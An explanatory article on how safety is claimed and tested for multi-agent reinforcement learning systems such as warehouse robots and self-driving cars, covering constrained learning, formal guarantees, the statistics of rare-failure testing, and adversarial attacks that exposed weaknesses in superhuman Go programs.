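# Safety-critical uses of multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the case for guarantees over testing

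## Multi-agent reinforcement learning and what a safety guarantee claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher scores. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this with several machines or programs at once in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to warehouse robots, drones, traffic signals and cars, where a mistake can injure someone or wreck equipment. They often describe such systems as "safe", but these claims differ widely in strength.

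### Two robots in one aisle

Suppose a warehouse aisle is too narrow for two robots to pass, except at a bay halfway along. Each robot is an agent, meaning a machine or program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Several times a second it reads its position and speed and what its sensors detect of the other robot, then drives forward, reverses or waits. Its policy is the rule that turns these observations into an action, and is usually a neural network. The designer sets a reward, perhaps 10 points for a delivery minus a tenth of a point for each second on the way. Before training, the robot chooses actions more or less at random. It has to try actions whose results are still unknown (exploration), and the training program then adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely.

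One robot's score depends on what the other does. Driving forward is right if the other robot waits in the bay, but causes a crash if the other robot also drives forward. Any model of the aisle therefore has to include both robots. The joint state is the situation of all agents together, here the positions and speeds of both robots. The joint action is the combination of actions the agents take at one moment.

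The standard model of multi-agent reinforcement learning is the Markov game. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a finite set of agents; a set of joint states; a set of actions for each agent, which together make up the joint actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next joint state given the current joint state and joint action; a reward function for each agent; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Each agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is its reward at step t. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next joint state depends only on the current joint state and joint action. Agents may share one reward, as robots with the same owner normally would, or have rewards that conflict.

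### Training together, acting alone

A single computer could control both robots during and after training, but only with fast, reliable communication. Alternatively, each robot could learn by itself from its own sensors. Centralized training for decentralized execution is a compromise between the two. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes it as the most common approach, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of transport uses, also ranks it first.

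During training, a second network, the critic, receives the joint state and joint action and estimates how much reward will follow. The training program uses that estimate to correct each robot's policy, which receives only that robot's own observations. If robot A drives forward and has to stop because robot B has just left the bay, a critic that receives B's action can attribute the lost time to B's move, so A does not unlearn a sensible habit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that engineers drop the critic once training ends. Each robot then acts on what it can sense or what the others transmit.

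The central phase of training requires joint information, which is hard to collect on a real warehouse floor. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this phase typically takes place in a simulator. A policy trained this way has learned only from a simulation of the warehouse before it is deployed there.

Agents that learn side by side also face a difficulty that a lone learner does not. Robot B may at first spend most of its time in the bay, so robot A learns to drive forward. Once B learns to do the same, A's habit leads to a crash in the same observed situation as before. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that the same action in the same observed state can bring a different distribution of rewards and next states because the other agents have changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving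 target problem. Convergence proofs for single-agent learning assume a fixed environment, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, notes that this assumption fails here. Agents that ignore one another's learning may never settle, although in practice they often do well enough. Non-stationarity also limits testing, since a thousand safe trips by A alongside one version of B are weak evidence that A will be safe alongside the next version.

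### What counts as unsafe

An unsafe state is a joint state that must never occur. For the aisle, it is any state in which the robots are a minimum distance r or less apart. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the safe set as all joint states with ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ > r for every pair of robots i and j, where p is a position. It defines a safe system as one in which no trajectory that starts in the safe set ever leaves it. In other words, no reachable state is unsafe, where a state is reachable if the policies and the chance events in the model can bring the system there from a permitted start.

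Two robots that never move satisfy the safety requirement, so Garg and colleagues distinguish safety from liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as a delivery. They also separate properties that one robot can check alone, such as its distance from a shelf, from those that exist only in the joint state. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars, each unaware of the other, that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, although either decision alone would be harmless.

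Agents can be in a state where they have not collided but can no longer avoid a collision. Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 2 metres per second and can each brake at 2 metres per second squared, so that each needs 1 metre to stop. If they are 1.5 metres apart, they will collide whatever they do. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) criticises existing methods for rarely taking such states into account. The states from which the agents can stay safe indefinitely form a controlled invariant set, which is smaller than the set of collision-free states, and a guarantee has to keep the robots inside it.

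A safety claim also needs to specify whether it covers training, deployment or both. Robots that learn in the real world explore there, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues warn that they may break, with catastrophic results, while they are still learning. In a simulator, a crash only wastes computing time, so only the finished policy needs to be safe. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, distinguishes soft constraints, which leave exploratory actions alone and aim for a policy that eventually complies, from hard constraints, which change the agent's actions during exploration. A guarantee for training does not carry over to deployment. If engineers remove the component that blocked dangerous actions during training, the trained policy has no guarantee.

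### Four claims of rising strength

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) sorts safety into three levels: the design encourages the robot to respect a constraint, the robot respects it with a stated probability, or the robot always respects it. In most constrained multi-agent learning, the claim is a limit on expected cost, which is a fourth level between the first two.

The weakest approach to safety is a penalty in the reward. Suppose a robot loses 50 points for a collision, and rushing past the bay gains it 1 point per trip in saved time but causes a crash once in a hundred trips. Collisions take away only half a point per trip on average, so the best policy under this reward is to rush and sometimes crash. A penalty of 200 points would make rushing a net loss. Garg and colleagues report that some finite penalty always suffices in theory, but that very large ones make the reward so variable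 that learning suffers. The multi-agent navigation studies they reviewed reached 100 per cent safety in tests with few agents, but violation rates exceeded 3 per cent with eight agents in one study and with twenty in another.

A limit on expected cost takes collisions out of the reward and counts them separately. Gu and colleagues add cost functions to the Markov game, which makes it a constrained Markov game, and require that

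E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ c,

where E stands for the average over all the ways a trip can go, Cₜ is the cost at step t and c is the limit. Let a collision cost 1, ignore the discount for a moment, and set c at 0.01 per trip. Ninety-nine clean trips and one collision average exactly 0.01, so the policy complies. A warehouse that runs 10,000 trips a day can have 100 collisions a day from a system that meets its constraint.

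The discount loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so a policy that crashed on every trip, always at step 500, would still be under the limit of 0.01. The average also runs over starting positions. If one trip in a hundred begins with the robots almost touching, the policy may crash on all of those trips and still meet the limit. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) objects that meeting the limit provides no safety probability for a given start. Setting c to zero would solve this in theory, because if costs are never negative, their average can be zero only when there are no collisions. But a training program only estimates that average from the trips it has sampled.

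A limit on the probability of failure requires the chance of any collision during a stated period to be at most p. A late collision counts as much as an early one. The length of the period matters because risk accumulates over repeated trips. A 1 per cent chance of collision per trip becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision in a hundred independent trips. To prove such a bound, engineers need a statistical model of whatever is uncertain, such as wheel slip or sensor noise, and the bound is only as reliable as that model.

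The strongest claim is a proof that failure cannot occur if stated assumptions hold. The proof usually works by induction. It defines a set of joint states that includes every permitted starting state and no unsafe state, then shows that from each state in the set, every joint action the system allows keeps it in the set. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state. Shields, which block or replace actions according to a model, and barrier functions, which limit actions so that a numerical measure of safety never drops below zero, both rely on this argument. For the aisle, the assumptions might be that the brakes deliver at least 2 metres per second squared, that position readings are accurate to within 5 centimetres, and that no command arrives more than a tenth of a second late.

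A safety guarantee is a proof of this kind, or a proof that the probability of failure is at most a stated value. A claim based on counting failures in tests, simulation or use is a claim of empirical safety, however few failures there are.

### Constrained learning in practice

Gu and colleagues proposed two constrained methods for training several agents together, and later papers often compare their own methods against these. In Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), the agents update one after another in random order. Each searches for a policy that raises the estimated joint reward, given the changes the agents before it have just made. The new policy must stay close to the old one, and the estimated cost, plus a margin for the agents' changes, must stay within the limit. Gu and colleagues prove that under this procedure the reward never falls and the cost limits hold at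 every iteration.

The proof relies on a measure of how much the policy changes in the state where it changes most, which takes too much computation to calculate. The working algorithm instead uses an average over sampled states, along with linear approximations of reward and cost. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy can exceed the cost limit, and they add a recovery step that lowers the cost when this happens. Garg and colleagues note that the theorem assumes a first policy that already complies, exact knowledge of future reward and cost, and an exact solution to each optimisation, and that these conditions may not hold in practice.

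Lagrangian MAPPO adds a penalty for excess cost to MAPPO, a multi-agent version of a widely used training algorithm. It maximises reward − λ(cost − c), where c is the cost limit, and raises the penalty weight λ as long as the cost exceeds c. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as faster to compute than MACPO on most hard tasks, but says it does not guarantee hard constraints.

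In the original simulations, agents controlled different body parts of one robot, which had to move without touching forbidden areas. Both methods brought the cost close to zero, while unconstrained algorithms mostly broke the limits. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses a different simulated test, in which three agents must push one load to a goal without letting it touch any obstacles. The figures below are averages over six training runs, each tested on 500 episodes.

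| Method | No contact, one obstacle | Goal reached without contact, one obstacle | No contact, three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 10.4% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| MACPO | 9.1% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Lagrangian MAPPO | 33.4% | 7.0% | 21.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 82.0% | 35.6% | 17.4% |

With one obstacle, MACPO avoided contact no more often than plain MAPPO, and it never reached the goal. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the shared cost, which shows that the team hit something but not whose push was at fault, so correcting all three robots equally leaves them in deadlock. Their own method calculates how strongly each agent's action influenced the violation and divides the cost accordingly. They were testing rivals to that method, and the older methods did better in a simulated traffic network. There, all three constrained methods kept overloads similarly low, though MACPO and Lagrangian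 MAPPO let fewer vehicles through. Still, MACPO's theorem about cost at every iteration applies to its ideal form, while the 9.1 per cent rate of clean episodes comes from the version people can run.

Later methods have often changed how agents are trained while making the same kind of safety claim. Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, treat one car as leader and another as follower, and report better reward and safety than both older methods on their own benchmark of merges, roundabouts and intersections. They again limit only discounted expected cost. Li and Azizan set a stronger requirement, safety at every state the agents visit, and prove convergence for systems with finitely many states and fully predictable dynamics. For larger problems they approximate the scheme with neural networks, and their evidence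 of safety there is empirical, based on fewer violations than other methods.

### The argument for guarantees, and the reply

The case for guarantees starts with the number of joint states, of which tests can cover only a small sample. In an aisle divided into 20 cells, two robots have 400 combinations of positions and ten robots have about ten trillion, even without counting speeds. Collisions depend on the combination, so showing that each robot behaves well on its own proves little, and a neural network that behaves well in one state may behave badly in a neighbouring one. Measuring how often rare failures occur takes a great many trips, and on a real floor each failure is an accident. A proof covers every joint state in its model, including those that nobody thought to test. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues conclude that many safety-critical uses need provable safety even during learning. *A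 Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes hard limits as appropriate wherever a single violation would be catastrophic, as with a car collision.

The opposing view is that a proof applies to a model, and only real-world use gives evidence about the real world. If dust on the warehouse floor halves the braking force, each robot needs 2 metres to stop instead of 1, so robots proven safe on a clean floor can crash. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls for extensive road trials because some failures emerge only in uncontrolled surroundings. Garg and colleagues, who want guarantees, concede that those for learned barrier functions and constrained learning do not hold in practice, because nobody can meet the assumptions. They say the guarantees for shields do hold in practice, provided that the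 user knows the dynamics and can construct a valid shield. Hard limits also reduce performance, since a cautious model stops robots that could have kept going.

Checking a proof's listed assumptions seems far easier than sampling trillions of joint states, because engineers can measure braking force, sensor error and delay one at a time. These measurements do not cover assumptions that the proof relies on but does not list.

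### How much of this is in service

Evidence from real-world use is scarce because most of this learning has only been tested in simulation. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most studies of reinforcement learning for connected devices, in fields such as building automation, traffic management and railways, rely on simulation and have not reached physical deployment. It cites two independent surveys, covering power grids, traffic control, factories, vehicles and robots, that came to a similar conclusion. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* finds that the overwhelming majority of driving studies are confined to simulation. These findings cover both single-agent and multi-agent learning. The driving review also focuses on research built around one simulator, CARLA, which biases its sample toward simulation.

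For multi-agent work, *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the simulators that stand in for real applications, including SUMO and CityFlow for city traffic and MetaDrive for driving. Constrained methods have also been tested in simulation. Gu and colleagues left physical tests to future work in 2021, as did Zheng and colleagues in 2026. These findings don't show how many jointly trained systems are in daily service. A machine in daily service may have been trained as a single agent or by an undisclosed method, in which case its record is not evidence about multi-agent training.

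## What testing can show about rare failures

Most tests of jointly trained machines take place in simulators, where engineers can run millions of trips at little expense. The same arithmetic determines how much a long record without failures shows, whether it comes from a simulator, a test track or a public road.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose two robots collide on each trip with the same unknown probability p, and that one trip has no influence on the next. The chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

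(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the same formula for a treatment that has harmed none of its first n patients. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

After 300 trips without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. After 10,000, it could be as high as 0.03 per cent, which would mean three collisions a day in a warehouse that runs 10,000 trips a day. One collision during the test raises this upper limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of test trips, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

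The bound holds only if the software stays the same, the test trips are independent of each other and resemble the trips in service, and someone notices every failure. Repeating a trip from the same start in a simulator with no randomness adds no evidence, because the second run is identical to the first.

A machine that fails on average once in a million hours has about a 90 per cent chance (e^(−0.1)) of getting through 100,000 test hours without a failure. If an operator then buys 10,000 of these machines and runs each for 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 50 million hours a year and has about 50 failures. The failure-free test showed only that the rate was below 3 in 100,000 hours, which would allow up to 1,500 failures a year in this fleet.

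To support a claim of one failure in a million hours, a machine must run for 3 million hours without failing. A machine that only just meets the claim has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to fail only about once in 30 million hours, roughly 30 times less often than claimed.

### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The calculation uses only the number of miles and failures, so it applies however the cars learned to drive. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which is about 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving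 day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Testing for more common failures takes far less driving. To show that they match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. For reported crashes of any kind, they would need to drive 1.6 million miles without one.

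The 275 million miles are a minimum, because that figure applies only if there are no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to measure the death rate to within 20 per cent. This requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 per cent confidence, and at the human rate 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Safer cars are harder to assess because they would have to drive further to produce as many deaths. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, a test with an 80 per cent chance of confirming it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. For a 5 per cent improvement, the same test would take 215 billion miles.

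These figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles. They conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before they release the cars, and that some uncertainty will remain even with better methods. The argument is weaker after release, because a large commercial fleet covers the distance much faster than a hundred test cars, though its passengers and everyone else on the road then bear the risk of the testing.

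### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers of flight controls and reactor shutdown systems faced the same problem long before anyone trained robots together. Civil aviation, for example, aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot confirm failure rates this low. Both concern hand-written programs, but their core argument depends only on whether a program's outputs are right or wrong, so it applies equally to a neural network.

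Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start with a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would therefore take more than a million years of testing with a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel.

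Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could do better by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from a real program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running.

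Running tests faster than real time works for a system that receives one input a day, because a computer that handles each input in a tenth of a second can complete a test of the expected length in 1.3 years. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at a tenth of a second per input saves no time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. For an observer who begins with no useful knowledge, the chance that a program runs for a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

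t₀ / (t₀ + t).

This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. This observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini also explain why debugging improves reliability less and less over time. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

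Such reliability may still be achievable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But the evidence came from very many copies in service, and Littlewood and Strigini were asking whether anyone could have justifiably believed this beforehand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

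In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and found its message still valid but one detail out of date. Cheaper and faster computers now allow very extensive simulated testing, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle. More of the doubt now concerns the test equipment, including the program that decides whether each output was correct. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into the earlier paper. What testing can show depends on the system and on how many trials its owner can run. If a collision between two slow robots only dents a crate, one collision in 100,000 trips may be acceptable, and 300,000 trips without a collision would support a claim that the rate is no higher than that.

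### New software and new simulators

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues against relying on mileage to show that a car is safe. Its lemma states that if an event has probability p below 0.1, the chance of never seeing it in 1/p independent samples is at least e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent. The proof raises both sides of the inequality 1 − p ≥ e^(−2p), which holds for p in this range, to the power 1/p. For small p the true chance is close to e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. A test of that length therefore cannot reliably distinguish a car that causes accidents at rate p from one that never causes any.

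Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes about one death per million hours and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that level of safety would take a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and by the 3/n rule 95 per cent confidence would take three times as much. The factor of a thousand is their own estimate of what the public will accept, and Mobileye was proposing formal safety rules as the alternative to mileage, but the lemma does not depend on either.

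They add that changing a single line of the planning software resets the count to zero, because nobody can be sure that the change has not introduced a new failure. This is too strict for some changes, such as a correction to the text on a display. It is much more plausible for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter every weight and so change the network's behaviour in any state. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly argued that a bad repair can make a program less safe by an unlimited amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time.

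Simulation would make those reruns practical if the simulator were accurate. Suppose engineers have checked a simulator against real traffic for one driving policy, and the two accident rates agree to within one in a billion. They then switch to a new policy that makes an odd manoeuvre once in, say, a hundred million hours, confusing human drivers and causing a crash. The old policy never made this manoeuvre, so the comparison with real traffic didn't test how simulated drivers react to it, and the simulator may be wrong for the new policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the policy itself.

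They accept that engineers can check a car's sensing largely on recordings, because the car's actions have little effect on whether its camera recognises a lorry. They object to relying on recordings to test driving decisions, because the car's choice of when to pull out affects what the lorry's driver does next. This problem gets worse when the other agents are also learning.

### What several agents change

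Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states, counting only their positions. A simulator that checked a million states per second would need about three million years to check them all.

The 3/n bound, however, does not depend on the number of states. 10,000 clean trips limit the failure rate to 3 in 10,000 whether there are 400 joint states or 10²⁰, just as an opinion poll of a thousand voters works about as well for a large country as for a town. But the test trips must be a fair sample of trips in service. This is hard to arrange with several learning agents, because the robots' own policies determine which situations arise. For example, a new policy that keeps robots closer to the shelves will create jams at the shelf ends that the old test trips seldom included.

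Engineers can reduce the number of cases by testing robots in pairs. Two robots on 100 cells have only 10,000 combinations of positions, and a simulator can try them all. This is enough if a third robot never affects what the two do. But a policy that takes several neighbours as input may brake correctly for one robot and fail to brake when a second appears behind the first.

Because the agents change as they learn, the bound also covers only the partners that took part in the test. It does not apply to a floor where only half the robots have received an update. If ten robots work together for 1,000 hours, the test produces 10,000 robot-hours but only 1,000 hours of evidence about that team.

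A second robot is a weaker safeguard if both robots tend to make mistakes in the same encounters. Many collisions require both to err, and if each errs once in a million encounters and the errors are independent, both err together once in a trillion. Butler and Finelli examined the same reasoning for flight computers that run three separately written programs and use the majority output. They describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. One likely reason, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Errors are even less likely to be independent when robots run copies of one policy, because every copy has the same faults.

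### Go programs that lost to weak opponents

Go provides the clearest evidence of how much a failure rate can depend on the other agent. The game involves no physical danger, and all the results below come from games between programs, except for some in which human experts copied the attacks. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play, training a policy against or alongside copies of itself. It plays far better than any human. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits".

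In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program purely to beat it. This adversary could query KataGo's network for its choice in any position but could not inspect the network's internal workings. Trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a threat KataGo did not respond to until too late. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of games.

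The adversary was a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack also works against several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

Tests against strong players would not have revealed this weakness, however many games they included. A thousand wins against professionals show only that KataGo rarely loses to professionals. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and the adversary steered the game into positions that strong players had no reason to reach.

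Idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the practical version fell far short of that. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, so the Go program settles into a faulty way of judging whether a group of stones is safe. The same could happen to robots trained only alongside copies of themselves.

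Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already started adding practice games that began from ring positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they built a Go program around a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, to see whether the usual type caused the weakness.

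| Defence | Against the attacks it had trained on | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | No losses to the original attacker | Lost 91% of games at 512 visits to one attacker; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 visits to another |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage of games | Lost 81% at 512 visits to one attacker and 42% at 65,536 visits to another |
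| Different type of network | Had no such training | Still lost to ring attacks |

The attackers used much less computing power than the programs they beat. The one that won 91 per cent of games used 6 per cent as much as its victim, and it had found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's win rate fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536. Even the lower figure is a high rate of losses for a superhuman player against a program of this kind.

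When testers find no weakness, they may just have searched poorly. During the nine rounds, three versions of the defended program held up fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them, and a tester might have stopped there and declared success. The final attacker then beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those versions had been no more robust than the last one, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

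The Go win rates show what happens with the worst partner. They do not predict how often warehouse robots from a single owner will collide, because those robots are not trying to make one another crash and mostly meet ordinary partners. The results matter more for cars, which share the road with strangers, some of whom learn that a cautious machine will always give way. They also show that even an unskilled partner can expose a fault by behaving in a way that was missing from training.

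### Testing where the danger is

Engineers can also test a system by training an opponent to find its failures, which suggests an answer to the mileage argument. Most test trips are uneventful, so engineers can skip them and concentrate on dangerous encounters.

Suppose two robots reach the passing bay at the same instant once in 10,000 trips, and collide in one out of 100 such meetings. That is one collision per million trips, so ordinary testing would need about ten million trips to see ten collisions. If every test instead starts with the robots about to meet at the bay, 1,000 tests will produce about ten. Engineers can then use a method called importance sampling, multiplying the observed rate, 10/1,000, by the frequency of such meetings, 1/10,000, to get the overall rate of one in a million.

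Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the idea to cars. They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres near the car under test, corrected for how rare those manoeuvres are in real traffic, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. A speed-up of that size would make it practical to test over the RAND distances.

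The estimate depends on knowing how common the dangerous encounters are. If engineers assume the robots meet at the bay once in 10,000 trips but they actually meet once in 1,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. Engineers can count meetings in an existing fleet's logs, but a new policy changes how often they occur. The simulated partners must also react as real ones would, so Mobileye's objection to simulators applies here too.

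A further assumption is that the list of dangerous encounters is complete. If robots can also collide because of a reflection from a newly polished floor, tests at the bay will never show it. Using ordinary trips to show that unlisted failures together occur at most once in a million trips would take three million trips without a failure, so the original problem remains for everything the list leaves out. Engineers can sometimes use physics to rule out some of the unlisted encounters. Two robots ten metres apart that can move at most 2 metres per second cannot collide within the next two seconds, whatever their policies do, so tests of the next two seconds can skip those states.

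Littlewood and Strigini raise a more general difficulty. Mechanical engineers can test a beam under loads heavier than it will ever carry and be confident about lighter ones, because a beam responds continuously to load. But software failures come from particular combinations of events, and often no single quantity measures how hard a test was. A policy that copes with two robots racing into the bay may still fail when they approach slowly.

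### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so a test can measure their rate sooner. If a fleet has a thousand near misses for every collision, and a new policy halves the near misses, it seems reasonable to expect half as many collisions.

This works only if the ratio of near misses to collisions stays the same, and it may change with the policy. Penalising robots for coming within half a metre of each other will reduce close passes, but it may not reduce collisions in which a sensor misses the other robot altogether. A robot that detects nothing won't brake or swerve, so there may be no near miss beforehand. The near-miss count would then fall while the collision rate stayed the same.

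To learn the ratio for the new policy, the engineers have to count its collisions, which counting near misses was meant to avoid. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring a rate to within 20 per cent takes 96 collisions.

Developers of self-driving cars have often reported disengagements, the occasions when a human safety driver takes over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can keep the number of disengagements low by testing on quiet roads. They also doubt that the link between near misses and accidents holds in the rare, difficult cases at issue. Near misses are still useful for finding faults, because an engineer who studies one may discover its cause and remove it, even if the ratio of near misses to accidents isn't fixed.

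### Adding what is already known

Engineers seldom start a test in complete ignorance. They may have a record of similar systems, a careful development process or a proof about part of the design, and Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of a further t clean hours as

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ,

where t₀ is the failure-free test time, and a and b describe the observer's belief before the test. With a = 1, b works like a credit of clean hours. An observer who starts with a credit of a million hours gives the system even odds of running for another million. After 1,000 clean test hours that figure becomes 1,001,000. Nearly all the confidence was there before the test began, so it is only as good as the reasons for the initial belief.

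The choice of prior matters even when an observer claims to know nothing, because ignorance can be expressed mathematically in several ways. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives an upper limit of about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, gives about 1.9/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn about such conflicts and recommend that analysts put all the information they have into the prior. They argue that this is better than deliberate caution, because cautious bounds can mislead when used in later calculations.

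Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others developed largely at City University in London, takes the opposite approach. The assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the system has no fault that could cause a collision. Littlewood and Strigini call this figure the probability of perfection. The assessor says nothing about how bad the system is otherwise. If the remaining 10 per cent of belief sits at a single failure probability p, the chance of failure on the next trial, after n clean ones, is

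0.1·p(1 − p)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1·(1 − p)ⁿ].

A large p would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a tiny p does little harm, so the worst value lies in between, close to 1/n. There the expression equals about 0.04/n, and no other way of spreading the 10 per cent gives a higher result. An observer with a uniform prior would put the chance of failure at about 1/n, so the assessor's one belief reduces the necessary testing by a factor of about 25. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion trials would take about 40 million clean trials.

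The 90 per cent is hard to justify. One source of evidence is the record of the development process. If the process has succeeded k times out of k, an observer with no prior knowledge of its success rate should estimate the chance of another success as (k + 1)/(k + 2), a rule that Littlewood and Strigini apply to software methods. Ten successes give 92 per cent. But success here means that the earlier systems had no dangerous faults, and their owners know only that none has appeared so far. The new system must also resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between two pieces of software, let alone between two policies trained with different partners.

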